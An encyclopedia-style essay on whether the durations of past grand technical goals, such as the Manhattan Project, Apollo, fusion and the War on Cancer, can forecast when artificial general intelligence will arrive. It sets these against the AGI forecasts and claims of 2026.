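# Past Grand Technical Goals as a Guide to When AGI Will Arrive

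## The argument from past goals to the date of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, at no greater cost. Researchers have pursued something like it since the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop gave the field of artificial intelligence its name. Most forecasters still place AGI in the future, but they disagree widely about when it will arrive. Some extrapolate from the recent progress of AI systems, while others look at how long past technical goals took to reach. Governments and scientists have set large technical goals before, including the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, fusion power and a cure for cancer, and organised efforts to reach them. Some of those efforts succeeded within a few years, while others are still running after half a century. If AGI is a similar goal, the time the earlier ones took is evidence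 about when it will arrive.

Issawiki's short encyclopedia entry *Reference class forecasting on human achievements argument for AI timelines* lists "ambitious STEM technology" and "notable mathematical conjectures" among the groups of past achievements to which AGI could be compared. Its main example is a report from the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, in which Tom Davidson derives a probability of AGI from such groups, then adjusts it for the number of researchers and spending on computation.

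### Forecasting from a record

Suppose a couple wants to extend their house. The builder studies the drawings, adds up the weeks for foundations, walls and roof, and promises to finish in six months. A neighbour who knows nothing about building ignores the drawings and asks how long other people's extensions took. She finds twenty in the same town. Four were finished within six months, six more by month nine, five more by month twelve and three more by month eighteen, and two are still unfinished.

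Those twenty extensions are her reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the current one. Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of that class and setting aside the details of the current case. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs within the class. Four of the twenty extensions were finished within six months, so the base rate for that outcome is 20%. Half were finished by month nine, so the neighbour would forecast nine months where the builder promised six.

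The hazard is the chance that something happens in the next period, given that it has not happened yet. Sixteen extensions were still unfinished at the end of month six, and six of them finished in the following three months, so the hazard for that quarter was 6/16, about 38%. For the quarter after that it was 5/10. Once a project is late, the hazard is the relevant number. If the couple's back wall is still open after month twelve, the fifteen faster projects no longer bear on their case. Theirs now belongs with the five slow ones, two of which never finished, so their chance of never finishing has risen from 10% on the first day to 40%. Similarly, the fact that AGI has not arrived after about seventy years of work is evidence about when it will.

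If a goal has a constant yearly hazard *h*, the chance that it remains unreached after *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. The chance of success reaches one half after about 69 years at a hazard of 1%, 34 years at 2%, and four years at 16%. AGI would therefore have an even chance of arriving by about 2060 if its hazard is 2%, or by about 2030 if its hazard is 16%.

The weak point in the neighbour's estimate is her choice of reference class. She could have counted only this builder's extensions, or only those on clay soil, and each class would have given a different base rate. Her data can't settle which class is right. House extensions are at least numerous and similar. Grand technical goals are few, and the atomic bomb and a cure for cancer have little in common except that someone announced them as goals.

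### The working definition, and what turns on it

Three parts of the definition of AGI largely determine which systems qualify. "Cognitive" excludes physical labour, so a system that cannot install a bathroom may still qualify. "Virtually any" excludes a system that is superb at programming but poor at most other office work. The cost clause excludes mere demonstrations. An AI accountant that cost a hundred times an accountant's salary would be a scientific achievement, but few firms would use it.

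Other definitions of AGI set different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, requires only that AI do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models largely drafted the review under its authors' direction. The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks about machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people.

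The wording of a survey question can move the predicted date of AGI by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest AI Impacts survey, gives the results from 1,580 researchers who answered in December 2024. Their date for a 50% chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply was 2042, while their date for the automation of every occupation was 2098. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so wide, though they think definitions and the form of the question account for part of it. Agreeing on a definition would not end the disagreement over dates. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

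### Four premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI is a declared technical goal: a stated technical target with an organised effort behind it and a way to tell whether anyone has reached it.
2. Such goals have a known record of durations and failures.
3. The calendar year is the proper unit for measuring that record.
4. Forecasters have no better evidence to put in the record's place.

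Therefore a forecaster can infer AGI's date from the record of past goals. This "date" is a probability distribution over years, as with the neighbour's twenty extensions, and it may include a sizeable chance that AGI does not arrive this century.

Premise 1 can fail in two ways. First, AGI may lack a clear finish line. An atomic bomb either explodes or does not, but the same system can pass one test for AGI and fail another. Second, there may be no organised effort. Several companies are competing to build AGI, each with its own idea of what it is, unlike a single government office working to one deadline. On Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events, 91 forecasters put the launch of "a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI" in February 2028, so they do not think one has started. The first step is therefore to settle what counts as a declared goal. Whether AGI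 is one can be considered after the historical cases.

The cases that test premise 2 are the Manhattan Project, Apollo, controlled fusion, the total artificial heart, quantum computing and the War on Cancer, followed by figures on how late large goals run and how often they fail. Selective memory can bias this test, because most people know about the Moon landing but few could name an abandoned programme from the same decade. Even a sound record does not give a probability by itself. Laplace's rule of succession and Davidson's generalisation of it convert the number of years without success into a chance of success in the next year.

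Premise 3 matters most when the effort spent on a goal grows. If a programme spends about the same amount every year, each year is an equally good attempt and counting years is harmless. If spending doubles every year, the latest year contains more effort than all the earlier ones together, so a long history of failure is much weaker evidence than its length suggests. The test cases are genome sequencing, protein structure prediction and chess, where the inputs became exponentially cheaper. One proposal is to count units of effort instead of years. Rapid growth in AI investment also bears on premise 1, since it might make AGI a different kind of goal.

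Premise 4 is comparative, so the argument can succeed even if the historical record is not good evidence. The record only has to be better evidence than the forecasts people now make from AI's own progress.

### The forecasts of 2026

Three groups of forecasters give widely different dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Metaculus aggregates about 1,900 forecasters on its question about the first general AI system. The rival site Manifold reproduces the opening of that question's criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The AI Futures Project, a small research group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, gives its newest forecast in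 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The last column of the table gives the constant yearly hazard that would produce each forecast, a simple calculation that none of the forecasters made.

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date | Implied yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065 | about 2% |
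| Metaculus, late October 2026 | A single software system that passes several tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | Median November 2030, middle half from March 2028 to October 2036 | about 16% |
| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | about 30–60% |

The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the median expert considers 80% likely. Combining the two figures gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, rising to 50% in the later 2050s, though this is a rough estimate because each figure is a separate median. The superforecasters on the panel gave the same 80% and a conditional median of 2047.

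The three milestones are also not ordered from easy to hard. The Turing test on Metaculus, in which a judge converses with a machine and a human and tries to tell them apart, does not measure professional work. Sarma and colleagues also point out that some criteria of this kind include robotics, which the working definition of AGI leaves out. The AI Futures milestone is nearest to the working definition in scope, but it sets the standard at the level of top experts. The AI Futures Project calls this milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI and labels it "AGI" in its charts. Unlike the dates for the other two milestones, its dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, so they are too early for a reader who thinks a pause is likely.

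Even so, definitions cannot explain a gap between 2% and 30% a year. At 30% a year, the chance that AGI has arrived reaches one half in about two years. That leaves regulators and developers little time to deal with the risks, and Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. At 2%, the chance takes about 34 years to reach one half, and by then most of today's officials will have retired.

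### Whether better evidence exists

Lifland and colleagues base their forecast mainly on a November 2026 document from the research nonprofit METR. METR estimated that AI progress at the company Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. The forecasters converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. They then used several methods to extrapolate to the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Most of the methods gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest in the group, had until then given even odds that the milestone would come before 2029. In the most aggressive run of the group's model, the probability of a speed-up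 this large by November had been less than 4%.

Unlike the history of fusion, this is direct evidence about AI, but it is hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and the company then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Zvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* is sympathetic to the new forecasts but still puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is much more skeptical. He argues from figures published by OpenAI and Google that AI handles far shorter tasks in those companies' real work than on benchmarks, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

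Part of the gap comes from what the benchmarks contain. METR's best-known chart tracks the length of tasks that AI completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human professional. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) explains that these are mostly cleanly specified programming tasks, and that a 50% success rate usually means AI always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the middle group, but an employer who wanted to dismiss the whole staff would need AI to complete the last group too.

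The recent forecasting record nevertheless favours people who watched the trends. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with eighteen months of actual progress and found that nearly everyone had underestimated it, superforecasters and the general public most of all. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. The Forecasting Research Institute's own survey is a small example of the same pattern. Its median expert expected the longest task that AI could complete with 80% reliability to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, but a new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed.

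Accurate predictions over eighteen months are weak support for a date several years off, and the long-range forecasts have been unstable. The AI Impacts surveys gave 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, so the expected date moved nineteen years earlier in eight years. The Metaculus median for Anthony's (2020) question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was June 2033 in October 2025 and moved two and a half years earlier over the next year. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reconstructs Kokotajlo's medians as roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022. Most of these revisions were towards earlier dates, whereas fusion's expected date has repeatedly been postponed. The revisions may reflect real learning, but anyone who trusted the 2016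 survey's date would now have to discard it.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of forecaster, concludes that none seems especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues identify one reason, which is that the field has no resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's calibration. The median dates that forecasters gave in 2026 are all still in the future, so nobody can score them yet. The best argument for premise 4 is that the record of past goals does have resolved cases, in the form of dated successes and failures. Its defenders have to accept, however, that none of those cases is about AGI.

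## What counts as a declared goal, and when it has been reached

A forecaster who picks her cases after seeing how they turned out can get almost any answer from history, so she needs a rule for choosing them that she can apply without knowing the outcome. To count here, a declared technical goal has to meet five conditions.

1. Somebody stated the goal publicly before anyone knew whether it would succeed.
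2. The statement named a target, and not only a direction such as "faster computers".
3. An organisation put people and money into reaching that target.
4. The effort has a start date.
5. People outside the effort can test whether it has succeeded.

Requiring a public statement keeps failures in the record, because an announced goal counts even if its programme is later dropped without notice. Taken literally, though, this requirement would exclude the atomic bomb, because the American government kept the Manhattan Project secret until August 1945. A dated official document can replace the announcement, but this biases the record towards successes, because governments are more likely to reveal secret programmes that worked.

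Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses a similar class but adds a feasibility filter. He counts any "ambitious but feasible technology that a serious STEM field is explicitly trying to build". *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying* defines a goal as feasible if a large proportion of experts think it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion think it may be possible within some decades. This excludes perpetual-motion machines. The expert opinions must date from the start of the effort, because today's experts will tend to judge old goals that failed as infeasible, and excluding those goals would make the success rate look too high.

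### Cases that do not belong

A forecast that nobody is working to achieve is not a declared goal. In 1945 the writer Arthur C. Clarke described communications satellites that would stay above one point on the Earth. NASA hired a company to build such satellites in 1961, and in 1964 one reached the orbit Clarke had described. Only the programme's three years, and not the nineteen since Clarke's forecast, show how long an organised effort needs.

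Building projects that use known methods are also outside the class. The Channel Tunnel had a target, a budget and thousands of workers, but engineers had been boring long tunnels for over a century. Its backers could be wrong about the cost and the opening date, but people knew a tunnel was possible. As a rough test, a project is outside the class if a contractor could have priced it at the start from similar finished projects. Apollo is a borderline case, since much of the work was making rockets bigger. It still qualifies, because in May 1961 NASA had flown one astronaut for fifteen minutes and had never joined two spacecraft in orbit.

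Advances that people name only in hindsight are not declared goals. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in 1895 while studying something else, so there was no search whose duration could be measured. Including such discoveries would also distort the record, because it would add only successes.

### How the start and finish change the duration

The Moon landing is the easy case. On 25 May 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The crew of Apollo 11 returned on 24 July 1969, eight years and two months later. Counting from NASA's creation in 1958 gives eleven years, but the end date is the same.

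Whether fusion has succeeded depends on how the goal is defined. The American programme began in 1951. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, so by that test fusion took 71 years. If the goal is power on the grid, the effort has run for 75 years without success. Fusion is then a censored case, meaning that the goal is still unreached when the forecaster gathers her data, so she knows only its minimum duration.

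"Cure cancer" has a similar problem, because cancer is many diseases. President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. By the end of that decade, chemotherapy was curing most men with advanced testicular cancer, so if curing one cancer counts, the goal took less than ten years. Not every cancer can be cured even now, almost 55 years after the act. Counting from 1937, when Congress founded the National Cancer Institute, adds 34 years to either figure.

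The safest rule is to judge a goal by the endpoint its proposers named when they set it. Counting whichever milestone came first makes past goals seem quick to reach, while requiring the most ambitious version makes them seem unreachable.

### When work on AGI began

The usual start date for AGI as a declared goal is 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop. Its organisers had proposed a two-month study by ten people, based on the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Davidson uses 1956 as his main start date and checks his results against other start dates. The argument for 1956 is that general intelligence has been an explicit aim of the field since its founding. However, for most of the following decades, most AI researchers worked on narrower problems, such as chess or speech recognition, and had little money for anything more general.

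AGI could also be said to have become a declared goal in about 2000. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, and in the early 2000s Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel adopted it as a label for researchers who wanted to return to AI's original ambition. The goal had hardly any funding at that point.

The founding of today's laboratories best fits the requirement of an organised effort. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and OpenAI followed in December 2015. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind in August 2026, has said that AGI remains its guiding ambition (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). But a forecaster who counts from 2010 discards 54 years of failed attempts, and she needs a reason to think they were not real attempts.

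The table gives the number of years from each start date to four possible arrival dates for AGI. The first column of figures is for the case where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was AGI. The others use median dates from the forecasts and surveys described earlier.

| Start | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Metaculus, 2030 | Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2050 (if this century) | AI Impacts survey, every occupation automated, 2098 |
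|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, Dartmouth workshop | 70 | 74 | 94 | 142 |
| 2000, "AGI" comes into use | 26 | 30 | 50 | 98 |
| 2010, DeepMind | 16 | 20 | 40 | 88 |
| 2015, OpenAI | 11 | 15 | 35 | 83 |

The shortest of these durations is about three years longer than Apollo's, and the longest is nearly twice as long as fusion has taken so far. The last column is the least reliable. Sarma and colleagues report that the surveyed researchers' median forecast for full automation moved from 2164 to 2116 in a single year, and then to 2098 in the latest round. They also distinguish an AI's technical capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. Full automation requires deployment, so it differs from technical capability as a power station differs from a fusion experiment.

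### Rival finish lines

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, quote this definition as one of many, and argue that the term has no precise meaning and that companies choose the definitions that suit their finances. They point out that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is also pursuing AGI, has said he has no one-sentence definition of it.

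The AGI Society, an association of researchers that runs a conference and a journal on the subject, collects many tests for AGI in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) and concludes that none is generally accepted. They include Alan Turing's imitation game, the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and the Nilsson Employment Test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid for. In a newer test, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set ten very different tasks and would take success on eight as strong evidence of AGI.

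Some of these tests require things that the working definition of AGI does not. The coffee test, for example, requires hands. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and led it until August, has proposed a much harder intellectual test, which nearly every human would fail. His Einstein Test, described in The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

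### The claims of 2026

At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether the model met the definition. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports his fuller remark that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI's creation to about this time and perhaps to this model. This would mean recognising the advance in hindsight, even though OpenAI declared the goal years ago. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, then announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's charter is about economically valuable work, so its own benchmark of professional tasks, GDPval,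 was a natural place to look for evidence. But the company published no GDPval result for Astra, as EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) points out.

The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed more narrowly that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the aim. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, at the benchmark's release in March, the score depended on how many actions an AI needed compared with the second-best of ten first-time human players. The scorers squared the ratio, so an AI that took ten times as many actions got 1%. The best model at the time scored 0.37%.

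ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports two results for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It measured 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. That harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The 99.9% came from a second harness that preserves the model's own reasoning from one request to the next. In March the foundation had kept custom harnesses off its official ranking because they can contain human solutions to particular games. OpenAI says its changes do not target the benchmark, and the foundation now publishes both kinds of score. The higher score is therefore legitimate, but it isn't directly comparable with the 0.37%.

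Neither score shows that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize, which defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, called the result meaningful progress but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. Before Astra's release, Lukas Donkers, one of the benchmark's developers, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark would not prove that AGI exists, but that people could be confident it did not exist as long as the benchmark was unsolved. By that reasoning, a score of 62.7% would still be evidence against AGI, while a score of 99.9% removes that evidence without showing that AGI exists.

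The claims grew larger in November. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 19th-century conjecture about prime numbers. Two days later Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he did not identify the model or offer specific evidence. According to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours. LeCun's examples from robotics are weak evidence against AGI under the working definition, which excludes physical labour. Driving is a better example because most of the difficulty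 lies in seeing and judging.

Other well-placed people think AGI is close but not here. Hassabis told an interviewer in October that he expected it in two to three years. In December 2025 he had said five to ten years, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), which also reports that he has admitted using some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention. In April he had listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. In November the business-school professor Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a range of hard jobs, including launching a business. He was judging it against the standard of an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* he concluded that it "almost" met that standard, because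 it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

OpenAI has moved on to superintelligence. On 30 November, Brockman and the chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far such systems may surpass people. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Unlike "most economically valuable work", perplexity is a number that an outsider could check. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

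The evidence up to the end of November 2026 suggests that AGI has not arrived under the working definition. Mollick's standard covers only work on a computer, and a newer model than Astra still fell short of it. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which the company lists under professional work. The announcement gives no human score for comparison, so the figure is only suggestive, but it would be a strange result for a system that could do virtually any cognitive task. AGI is therefore a censored case for now. If Brockman's prediction about hindsight comes true, later forecasters will have to revise the record to show that AGI was reached in 2026.

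## Goals reached on time: the Manhattan Project and Apollo

The atomic bomb and the Moon landing are the standard examples of a government setting an enormous technical goal and reaching it quickly. The cost figures in the table come from *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service report. The workforce figures are commonly cited round numbers.

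| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | January 1942 (tentative), December 1942 (final) | 25 May 1961 |
| Deadline | None in public; the first estimate ran to 1944 | End of 1969 |
| Success | 16 July 1945, first test | 24 July 1969, crew back on Earth |
| Time from first commitment | 3 years 6 months | 8 years 2 months |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
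| Share of US GDP in the peak year | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Share of federal spending in the peak year | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak workforce | about 125,000 | about 400,000 |

The Manhattan Project finished the year after it was supposed to and cost some fifteen times the first estimate of about $148 million. The bomb also came too late for the war with Germany, which had prompted it. American scientists had pressed for a bomb because they feared Germany would build one first, but Germany had decided against a full programme in 1942 and surrendered ten weeks before the first test.

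Apollo met its public deadline with five months to spare, though its planners had hoped to be earlier. *The Apollo Decision and Its Lessons for Policy-Makers* (Logsdon, 1970) describes a NASA task force that judged a landing feasible by 1967. The rocket designer Wernher von Braun told Vice President Lyndon Johnson that 1967 or 1968 was possible with an all-out effort. Kennedy's promise of "before this decade is out" therefore allowed about two years of slack. President Eisenhower's science advisers had expected Apollo to cost $34–46 billion, but it cost $19.4 billion, or $25.4 billion in another NASA figure that Stine could not break down.

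Each programme took 0.4% of GDP in its most expensive year, a share that the largest AI companies together now exceed.

### What the engineers knew at the start

Physicists had worked out most of the science of the bomb before the project began. In 1933 Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction, in which a neutron splits an atomic nucleus, releasing more neutrons that split more nuclei. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium nuclei, but nobody knew whether enough neutrons would come out to keep a reaction going. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". *Failures in technology forecasting?*, an essay on famous predictions about new technologies, reports that he said 10% when colleagues pressed him for a number. The following year Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about a kilogram of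 uranium-235, a rare form of the metal, would be enough for a bomb. Their figure was far too low, but it showed that a bomb might fit in an aircraft. Fermi's team in Chicago started the first controlled chain reaction on 2 December 1942, a few weeks before President Roosevelt gave the project his final approval.

The largest unknown was how to make the fuel. One candidate, uranium-235, makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest, so ordinary chemistry is little help in separating it. The other, plutonium, hardly exists in nature and had to be made in large reactors that nobody had yet built. Stine explains that the project pursued both fuels because its managers could not be sure of producing either. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, enriched uranium while reactors at Hanford, Washington, made plutonium. Oak Ridge also tried several enrichment methods,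 and eventually ran the uranium through three of them in turn.

The duplication mattered in 1944. Designers at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, had planned for both kinds of bomb to use a gun that fired one piece of fuel into another, making a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction. That spring Emilio Segrè's group tested the first plutonium from a reactor and found that it gave off many stray neutrons. These would start the reaction before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would blow itself apart with a fraction of its intended force. Los Alamos gave up the plutonium gun in July.

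A small group at Los Alamos had been working since 1943 on a different method, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to react. The laboratory reorganised itself around implosion in August 1944 and tested a bomb of that type eleven months later. If implosion had also failed, the uranium gun bomb would still have been ready. Its designers trusted it so much that the Army dropped it on Hiroshima without a full test.

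Apollo's engineers started with working rockets, but none was nearly big enough. Von Braun thought a landing needed about ten times the performance of the rockets the Soviet Union then had. He saw this as an advantage for the United States, because the Soviets would also have to build something new. NASA was already developing a very large engine, the F-1. Its fuel burned so unevenly that some test engines destroyed themselves. From 1962, engineers set off small bombs inside running engines until they found a design in which the burning became steady again within a fraction of a second.

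NASA had not chosen a route to the Moon either when Kennedy gave his speech. It studied flying one giant rocket straight to the surface, assembling a ship in Earth orbit from several launches, and leaving a mother ship in lunar orbit while a small lander went down and came back. It chose the lander in July 1962, more than a year after the speech. That plan required two spacecraft to dock, so a separate programme called Gemini practised docking in Earth orbit in 1966. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts and stopped crewed flights for about twenty months, but the two years of slack in the schedule absorbed the delay.

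### When a technical push works

After the landing, American newspaper columnists suggested that the same concentration of effort could solve problems on Earth. The economist Richard Nelson was sceptical, and in his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto* he asked why a country that could put a man on the Moon could not solve the problems of its poorest city districts. He returned to the question in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited* (Nelson, 2011), contrasting the great advances against disease with the lack of progress in educating children.

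*On the Uneven Evolution of Human Know-How* (Nelson, 2002) explains this mainly by differences in feedback. Know-how advances quickly where people can try a variation, soon get a clear result, and repeat it elsewhere. These experiments also build up a science that guides later ones. Aircraft designers could test a wing in a wind tunnel without building the whole aeroplane, but teachers have no equivalent. A teaching method that works in one school often fails in another for reasons nobody can specify, and its lasting effects may take years to appear. Nelson calls it "a poor bet" to pour money into improving practice where understanding is this weak.

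Nelson and Daniel Sarewitz, a specialist in science policy, reduced the argument to three rules in a 2008 article in *Nature*. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* gives an account of them, which comes to this:

1. The technology itself contains most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution. A vaccine works reliably even in a badly run health system.
2. People can judge the result by criteria that are fairly clear and uncontroversial.
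3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

Where a problem fails these conditions, Sarewitz said, funders should expect success only over the long term, with a significant chance of failure.

Apollo satisfies all three rules. The bomb satisfies the first two but not the third, because in January 1942 there was no earlier bomb to improve and not even a working reactor. The project had well-tested physics to build on, so a strong science can apparently substitute for an existing technology. The rules are also a loose fit here because Sarewitz and Nelson wrote them for social problems such as illness and illiteracy. Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz (2016) describe them as a broad heuristic with advantages and disadvantages, and try to give them a more formal basis.

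American energy research differed from both projects, though it cost more than Apollo. Stine calculates that the government spent $118 billion on it between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars. The money was spread over 35 years, however, and the programme pursued a diversity of energy sources, commercial viability and environmental protection, goals that sometimes conflicted. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, point out that the government was effectively the only customer for the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas companies and households all over the world have to choose new energy technologies over cheaper and more familiar ones. They conclude that Manhattan and Apollo are misleading models for climate policy.

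Apollo's political circumstances were also unusual. The Soviet Union put the first man in space on 12 April 1961, and five days later the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs began to go wrong. Kennedy had put off a decision on NASA's Moon plans only weeks before. In 1970 Logsdon left open whether Apollo was a model for other national efforts or the product of a once-in-a-generation coincidence. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), he later concluded, reluctantly, that nobody could replicate Apollo.

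### Vaccines as a test of the conditions

Vaccines were the main example of a good technological fix in Sarewitz and Nelson's article. Twelve years later, Operation Warp Speed tested that judgement. The American government announced it in May 2020, aiming to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. It backed several companies and three types of vaccine, much as the Manhattan Project had backed two fuels. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the announcement. One of them, from Pfizer and BioNTech, had a large advance order from the government but no development money. Delivery was slower, and the government had shipped only about 50 million doses by the end of January.

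Much of the science was older than the programme. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify messenger RNA, the molecule that both vaccines use, so that it provoked much less inflammation. By 2017 researchers working on related viruses had also found a way to hold the coronavirus spike protein in the shape a vaccine needs. If the count starts in 2005, the vaccines took fifteen years rather than seven months.

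The same conditions did not produce an AIDS vaccine. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. In 1997 President Clinton invoked Kennedy's Moon speech and set a national goal of developing one within a decade. There is still no licensed vaccine. Researchers had an established technology to build on and a clear test, which was whether fewer people became infected. But HIV mutates quickly and hides in the body's own cells, and almost nobody recovers from it naturally, so there is no successful immune response for a vaccine to imitate. The cause-and-effect condition was arguably never met, but researchers learned how far it was from being met largely by trying to make a vaccine. A forecaster applying the rules in 1984 could easily have concluded that all three conditions were met.

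### The conditions applied to AGI

Of the three conditions, clear cause and effect is the most disputed for AGI. The best evidence for it is that as developers increase a language model's size, training text and computation together, its error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, which they can measure on small models and extend to larger ones. But nobody can tell from the curve at what point a model would be able to do virtually any cognitive task. Frisch and Peierls could at least calculate how much uranium a bomb needed, though their answer was badly wrong. No accepted theory gives the amount of computation that AGI needs, or shows that more computation would be enough. AGI may also need new ideas, if Hassabis's list of unsolved problems is right.

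Nelson offers the optimists some support. He argues that a technology can keep advancing without a strong science if people can reliably evaluate variations and copy the ones that work. Sailors, for example, learned that lime juice prevented scurvy long before anyone knew about vitamins. AI developers similarly don't fully understand why their training methods work, but they can measure the results and copy a successful system exactly.

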